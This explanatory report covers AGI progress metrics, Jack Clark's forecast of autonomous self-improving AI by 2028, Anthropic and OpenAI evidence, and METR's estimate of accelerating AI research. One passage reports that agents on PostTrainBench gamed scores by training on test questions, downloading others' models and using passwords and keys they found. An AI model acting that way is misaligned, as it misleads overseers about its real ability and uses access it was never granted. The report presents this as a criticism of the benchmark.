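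### An illustration with task lengths

Even with an agreed measure, the percentage depends on how one counts. METR's time horizon is a convenient example, though Brockman has not said he had it in mind.

If the starting point is a time horizon of one minute and the finish is a working month, or 167 hours, getting from one to the other takes about 13.3 doublings. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. That is 10.7 doublings from one minute, or 80% of the way, but 27 hours is only 16% of 167 hours.

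The remaining 2.6 doublings would take about nine and a half months at METR's latest rate of one every 3.6 months, so models would reach a time horizon of one working month around September 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, the doublings would take about a year and a half.

The choice of endpoints matters as well:

- Starting the count at one hour lowers the score from 80% to 64%. The wait stays the same, since the models are no further from the finish.
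- Moving the finish to a working year of 2,000 hours lowers it to 63% and stretches the wait to about 22 months.
- Asking for more reliability also lowers it. With the horizons that Huxiu gives for Astra, the model is 71% of the way to a working month at 50% success (12 hours) but only 46% at 80% success (70 minutes).

A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% would still not be AGI. It would fail half of the month-long tasks it attempted, and those would mostly be self-contained software tasks. METR's tasks test little of what a month in most jobs involves, such as working with colleagues, adapting when goals change halfway through, and using in the fourth week what was learned in the first.

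### An attempt to measure the percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does provide a scale. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One co-author is Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist whose objections Buntz sets against Brockman's claim, so the scale is not solely the work of people who think AGI is near.

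The score has ten parts worth ten points each, and 100% means reaching the human standard on all of them. Each part is divided further. For example, general knowledge has five areas worth two points each, and retrieval from long-term memory is split between producing ideas fluently (four points) and not making things up (six). The tests resemble those psychologists give to people, supplemented by existing AI benchmarks.

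| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

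A forecast based only on the two totals is hard to trust. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at that rate the missing 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers often work around such gaps instead of closing them, for example by letting a model reread a very long text because it can't remember it.

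The most serious criticism of the score is that a simple average lets excellence in one ability make up for failure in another, as Fourati argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories. Fourati combines a range of averages, from forgiving to strict, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit it.

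The equal weights are open to question too. Hearing counts as much as mathematics, so a deaf person with full marks on everything else would score 90% and fall short of "general intelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and no other set is obviously right. The weights make no difference at 100%, where a system has to pass everything, but they do affect the lower scores that people quote as progress. A system could score 80% by being slightly below the human standard everywhere, or by being perfect at eight of the ten abilities and incapable of the other two. The first system might need only more of the same training, while the second might need a new discovery.

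The 2025 paper predates Astra, so it does not score it. Astra's results on unfamiliar games and computer use suggest that it would do better than GPT-5 on reasoning and vision. But Huxiu observed that Astra discards the shorthand it invents for each game, which suggests that storing memories is still a weakness. If Astra scored zero on memory storage, its total score could be at most 90%.

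## Where does the 60% estimate of self-improving AI by 2028 come from?

The figure comes from *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), an essay that Jack Clark published on May 4 in his newsletter about AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic and heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for research on the wider effects of AI. He gives about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He gives a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and doesn't expect it in 2026.

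Clark's two estimates imply a 30% chance that such a system first arrives in 2028. If 2027 ends without one, that chance rises to 30 out of the remaining 70, or 43%.

### What would have to happen

Clark words the event in slightly different ways. Early in the essay, he describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, he describes the point when "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) the same week, he said people would be able to tell an AI "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do it.

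All three versions are about what the AI can do, so the forecast could come true at a company that keeps its researchers in charge, though outsiders would struggle to confirm an ability that nobody was using. Clark also expects an easier version within a year or two, in which an AI trains a successor to a model well behind the frontier. That would be a useful sign, but it wouldn't confirm the forecast, because frontier models cost far more and take the combined work of many people.

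### The evidence

Clark reasons that because AI systems are software, an AI that can program can do much of the work of building AI. He then goes through a series of tests, nearly all public, of programming and the routine parts of research.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early score | Latest score in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real problems reported in open-source software | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
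| METR's time horizon, 50% success | Complete mostly software tasks of increasing length | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 contests from the site Kaggle | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
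| PostTrainBench | Train small open models further so that they do better on a chosen test | None given | 25–28% (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for human work |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

The time horizon matters to Clark because many of a researcher's chores, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a few hours each and are now within the models' range. He also cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it reasonable to expect models to handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. That now looks too fast for public models, whose time horizons METR estimated at up to 27 hours in November.

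PostTrainBench comes closest to testing self-improvement directly. It gives an AI agent a small model to improve on one benchmark, then compares the result with the versions that professional developers trained and released. The agents' models scored about half as high as the developers' versions. Clark reports results from only one point in time, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The largest models the agents train have about four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by frontier standards.

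Clark also cites evidence that is harder to put in a table. AI systems increasingly write kernels, the low-level code that determines how efficiently chips perform a model's calculations, and they also manage teams of other AI agents. He concedes that kernels suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the result automatically. Almost everything in the table can be checked this way too, but decisions about which research to pursue are much harder to check.

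### How much creativity does AI research need?

Clark's case that AI can do the whole job, not just the engineering, rests on his claim that researchers mostly repeat a loop. They take a system that works, make it bigger or train it on more data, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. He calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only every few years. Much of the other research is rerunning experiments with different settings, which software can choose. So he argues that even a fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly.

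This step matters most, and he supports it with a description of the field rather than a measurement. We would also see a few famous ideas years apart if hundreds of smaller ideas, too minor to have names, produced much of the progress in between. Working out why a huge training run failed can also take insight.

Clark looked for signs of creativity in AI and in May found few. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems from the collection left by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one mildly interesting. Clark also noted that AI had produced no newer example of creativity to replace Move 37, the startling move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, and he counted this as weak evidence against his case.

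The mathematical evidence soon became much stronger. In October, Clark gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, which he published as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He cited AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and other long-standing questions, and said that AI had supplied core insights in many cases. He also said that the "singularity" had begun, meaning a period in which science moves too fast for people to keep up.

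These results weaken the view that AI can only recombine what it has read. They are less informative about AI research, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new idea for training a frontier model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Clark warned in May that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions.

### From the evidence to a number

Clark presents the 60% as his overall impression, not as the result of a formula. The test scores are data, but he had to judge whether the trends will continue, whether skill on benchmarks carries over to a working laboratory, whether engineering makes up most of research, and whether AI will be creative enough to do the rest by 2028. He doesn't give separate odds for these. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, uses forecasting models that calculate dates from explicit assumptions.

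A made-up example shows how much the estimate depends on judgment. If there is an 85% chance that AI can do all the engineering by the end of 2028 and, given that, a 70% chance that lack of creativity won't stop it from improving itself, the combined chance is about 60%. If both figures are 15 points lower, it is about 39%. We can't tell from the benchmark scores which pair of figures is better.

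Clark argues that AI can advance itself without much creativity, but he doesn't expect self-improving AI in 2027 because research needs some creativity and AI hasn't yet shown enough. These positions are consistent if AI without creativity could make only modest improvements. In that case, the 60% estimate depends largely on how soon AI becomes creative, which is the question he had the least data on.

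Unlike most forecasters, he says what a miss would mean. If self-improving AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he thinks its absence will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm". That seems too strong, because a miss could also result from a chip shortage, a trend that runs six months late, or a company's decision to hold back.

### Anthropic's internal evidence

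In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which adds data from inside the company. It gives no probability or date, and its timeline puts the point when AI begins to build models itself at "20XX?". *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. Clark and Favaro think progress is unlikely to stall, and that the evidence points toward a future in which AI does most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results. They call the third possibility, full recursive self-improvement, "plausible". That is more cautious than a 60% chance by 2028, but the two views could be compatible if a period of human direction comes first.

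The engineering figures are large, but several need a discount:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high.
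- Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 points more than six months earlier, with another copy of Claude judging what counted as success.

Anthropic also warns that the 52-fold result on its speed test depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, and doesn't mean that real models train 52 times faster. A more useful comparison is with a skilled researcher, who needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster.

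The most impressive example of AI doing research is an Anthropic project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

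Clark's forecast depends most on AI's ability to choose what to do next, which Anthropic tried to test. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

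Those win rates make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic selected moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that newer models have better judgment than older ones, but it isn't evidence that they have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

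Anthropic published a broader measure in September. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development by August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. This fast growth supports Clark's forecast. But the event he forecasts would happen without human supervision, and Anthropic didn't say how close it thought it was to that point.

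### The objections

Arun Rao puts the chance that AI will improve itself without humans by the end of 2028 at under 10%, though he thinks it possible by 2036. Rao (2026), in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, agrees that AI is speeding up AI research, but argues that Clark's evidence covers pieces of the work, while building a successor means controlling all of it. That includes choosing the research direction, dividing up scarce computing power, selecting the training data, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding whether the new model is any good. Much of the knowledge this requires is in people's heads, and benchmarks don't measure it.

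The best reply is that AI is taking over larger pieces of AI research each year, as seen in the growth of work that Claude leads. But the easiest pieces were probably automated first, so nobody knows whether the rest will be automated at the same rate.

Rao also points to harder tests. No model fully completed any task on ProgramBench, which requires writing entire programs instead of fixing bugs. Models also do badly on CL-bench, which tests learning from messy real-life context, roughly what a newcomer to a laboratory has to do. Clark would reply that new benchmarks always start out like this. On CORE-Bench, for example, models went from solving about one in five tasks to solving the benchmark in 15 months.

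His point about PostTrainBench is harder to answer. Some agents raised their scores by training on the test questions, downloading models that someone else had already trained, or using passwords and keys they found. A higher score may therefore mean that an AI cheated, not that it built a better successor, and people would have to check the work to find out.

Rao is also concerned about reliability. In a long project, one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything after it, so succeeding half the time is far from enough. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% success, which suggests that higher reliability will come later, not that it is out of reach. Astra's reported horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% are about 3.4 doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, the rate Anthropic gives, a rough estimate puts the 80% horizon a little over a year behind the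 50% one. The near-perfect reliability that Rao thinks necessary would take longer still, and even a one-year delay matters to a forecast with a 2028 deadline.

Rao's last main reason is hardware. A new frontier model needs chips, memory, electricity and data centers, and better software can't eliminate the wait for them. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one against Clark's forecast, which requires only one successor. AI companies already have the hardware to train new models, so the question is whether AI could train one without the companies' staff.

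The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a narrower objection from the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but sees less sign that they will acquire "research taste" or form a coherent long-term agenda. Clark and Favaro answer that taste may be another skill that AI eventually acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. They may be right, but their own test of research judgment is weak evidence that AI will acquire it within two years.

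A commenter on Rao's article raised a more basic problem by asking how anyone could tell whether one Claude model could create the next, since Anthropic isn't going to let it try. Clark's essay doesn't answer this. In a fair test, an AI would get a fixed budget to train a successor to a smaller model from start to finish, and outsiders would compare the result with the best a human team could do on the same budget.

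Rao's number isn't based on a calculation either. His reasons suggest that 60% is high, but they support an estimate of 25% about as well as one under 10%.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream that OpenAI dates to October 28, 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have an AI with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, a date that has now passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

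On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result itself.

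Most of OpenAI's figures show how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day. The 3.1 workdays are running time, and an agent can run all day and produce nothing of value. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) wrongly describes them as research output. Experiments per researcher also hit a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably too.

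The success figures are more relevant. Agents' success rates rose between January and July at most levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' work. Human interns need help too, so the interventions don't disqualify the system. But they weaken the support for the "few days" in the definition, because longer tasks presumably need more help.

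OpenAI probably met the target by its own modest definition. In July, before the announcement, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. Brown is not neutral, but choosing between the AI and a person is a better test than counting hours of use. No outside evaluator has confirmed the result, and OpenAI concedes that overall progress probably isn't accelerating as much as its individual measures are.

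Clark's forecast could fail even if OpenAI has its automated researcher on schedule in March 2028, because the company could still keep people in charge past the end of that year. OpenAI describes the researcher as working "under human supervision", whereas Clark forecasts self-improvement with no humans involved. The company also says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough.

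## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Clark's estimate depends on AI taking over more and more of the work of building AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is now the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the case.

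### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

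*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR did see their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates let METR put models that were never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A task is well-specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. AP (2026) did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Nobody has shown that the models are improving at the same rate on open-ended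 work.

The published part of the case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choices about how to analyze the scores. Other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

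The figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation presumably supports the lower estimate, and the second supports the higher one.

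The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. A LessWrong user replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a climb 1.63 times as steep as the old one. This matters for forecasts because such a jump may not happen again. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this idea was defensible based on public models alone, but the newer internal models lie too far above the old line.

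Even so, a doubling was more than some close observers expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the matter.

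A company's public report can leave out a lot about the speedup. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

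Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models Anthropic had earlier, on July 15, may already have crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

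### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and they used that figure to revise their forecasts. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

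Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI is speeding up their research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread that began in 2024, suggests that a change in training method could explain the faster progress without any help from AI. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and the large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) behind them. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor about a year later, and it may have adopted the same training method later too.

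This objection is serious because the new method gave OpenAI a lasting rise in pace, not a one-time jump. So Anthropic's year of faster progress doesn't show that AI caused it. Separately, Epoch AI, the research group that designed the index, found in April that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, driven by reasoning models. The gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

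METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right, since METR accepts that something other than AI probably mattered a lot at first. They disagree about what has kept the pace up in 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Progress at other companies is one way to test METR's explanation. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI agents, so if the agents roughly double the pace, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time. In November, nostalgebraist could see only one speedup at each company.

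### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

AI can help individual workers a lot and still speed up research only modestly. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes coding four times faster, coding then takes 10% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%. The project takes 70% as long, so it runs 1.43 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times faster.

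Finishing projects sooner doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either, because some projects fail and many wait for chips. In April, Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in output from Claude Mythos Preview, but it put the overall speedup of its research and development at "well short of" twofold, according to a July note from METR.

### What workers report and what an experiment found

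Estimates of uplift range from almost nothing to twelvefold. They differ in who was asked, when, and what the question was.

The best-controlled evidence comes from an experiment that METR began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study. The developers listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. In the earlier study, in early 2025, AI had made tasks take 19% longer.

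METR thinks the later results are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

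Surveys, by contrast, probably overstate the speedup. In METR's first study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

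| Source | Who | When | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, experiment | 10 veterans of the first study | From August 2025 | Time per task | 1.2× |
| METR, experiment | 47 new developers | From August 2025 | Time per task | 1.04× |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Own estimate of the value of their work | 1.4–2× |
| METR, survey | The same workers | February–April 2026 | Own estimate of speed | 3× |
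| Anthropic, staff poll | 130 research staff | March 2026 | Own estimate of output | 4× |
| Anthropic, informal polls relayed by Brinsa | Staff, voting with emoji | October 2026 | Own estimate of speed with the best internal model | 12× |

The workers in METR's survey gave a higher figure for speed than for value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. If the display wasn't worth a week of work, the gain in value is smaller than the gain in speed. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, and suspects that people who answer Anthropic's polls are thinking about speed.

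The same problem affects the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported. In its July note, METR estimates that the rise corresponds to researchers being 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. The true figure would be lower if Claude writes wordier code than people do, or if much of the extra code is barely useful.

Much of the rest of the gap comes from measuring at different times and in different settings. The experiment tested late-2025 tools on volunteers' own projects, while the twelvefold figure describes Anthropic's staff a year later, using a model that nobody else has. Both could be valid measurements of different things. But emoji polls are a poor way to measure speedup, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

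METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report criticized the staff survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". After the fourfold result came out, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define the speedup precisely and say what it believed the true figure was, and suggested that a third party interview the staff. METR's assessment did some of that, but the twelvefold figure still comes from the kind of survey that both groups had criticized.

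In early 2026, AI probably made a typical programmer between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. There is no comparably sober estimate for the autumn.

### How fast time horizons are growing

Time horizons are a separate check on the pace of progress, because METR measures them on public models from several companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and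 they are getting better at work that is hard to score.

Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is 1.9 times as fast as METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, a speedup close to the estimate for Anthropic. It is only 1.1 times as fast as the rate Anthropic cited in June, one doubling every four months. Progress on these tasks has clearly sped up over the past few years, but the case for a further large acceleration in 2026 depends on which of the two earlier rates is the baseline.

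The measurements are also getting harder to make. To show that a model has a 100-hour horizon, METR needs tasks of that length and skilled people willing to spend weeks on each.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra considers the Anthropic assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, though she didn't work on it or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubled pace that researchers are getting about a tenfold uplift.

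Cotra attributes progress to two sources, more computing power for training and better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra chips, doubling output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to ten because easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

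Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumed split between labor and chips. Tripling output would take less than five times as much labor if labor's share were 70% instead of half, and almost forty times as much if it were 30%.

More alarmingly, she argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, because better AI should give researchers a larger uplift, which should produce better AI sooner. A simplified version shows why the time can be so short. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes a year's worth of its former progress in six months. If every such step doubled the pace again, the next would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and any number of steps would fit into a single year. But if each step raised the pace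 by only 20%, the next one would take five months, and the whole series would take three years. We can't tell from METR's figures which of these is closer to the truth.

The futurist Ramez Naam expects fast AI progress but no runaway acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, that real research is harder than the tests, and that developers already need exponentially more resources to maintain a steady pace. New ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

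Cotra and Naam agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Her calculation includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and she concedes that AI's uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She also cautions that a tenfold uplift is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside than like each having a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done. Naam makes a similar argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), where he doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. They disagree about whether AI will improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

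A rough calculation puts both positions on the same scale. Suppose each unit of progress improves AI enough to add a further fraction of a unit, which adds the same fraction of itself in turn, and so on. If the fraction is one half, the total comes to two units. If it is one or more, the total grows without limit, which is the runaway. Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak for a runaway implies a fraction of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by 11% to 25%. If AI has really raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times the old rate, the fraction is about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but less than half of what a runaway needs.

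This calculation assumes that the pace has settled at its new level. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than 0.4, and it could strengthen further as AI takes over work that people still do. If nostalgebraist is right that the speedup came mainly from a new training method, the loop is weaker and Naam's figure may be about right.

Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's report, and based it partly on the lack of any signs of runaway acceleration. There are still no such signs, but a doubled pace at one of the leading companies is more than his view would suggest. It fits better with Lambert's prediction in March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), that AI would bring a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff.

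The argument about chips has also become somewhat weaker. Some economists make a strong version of it, that extra labor achieves little unless computing power grows just as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result rules this out, because progress sped up when research labor accelerated, even though growth in computing power didn't. He thinks a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Researchers with ten times as many ideas might have enough chips to test only three times as many. Some improvements may also appear only in much larger models, which would require bigger training runs however fast research became. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

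Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than he had thought, but "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster if AI takes over all AI research. Anthropic's pace during 2027 should help show which of the two views is right. It will soon reach several times the old rate if Cotra's extrapolation is correct, but will stay near double if the loop is as weak as the rough calculation suggests.

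## How do forecasting models turn trends into a date?

Lifland and colleagues, who revised their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, belong to the AI Futures Project. The group wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes more capable than its makers during 2027. The group has since published an online forecasting model that anyone can run with their own assumptions.

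The method has four steps. The forecasters choose a milestone, find something measurable to stand in for it, extrapolate the measurements, and then work out how AI's own help with research would change the pace. They have three main milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools;
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI;
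- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means when it writes "AGI".

### Finding a stand-in

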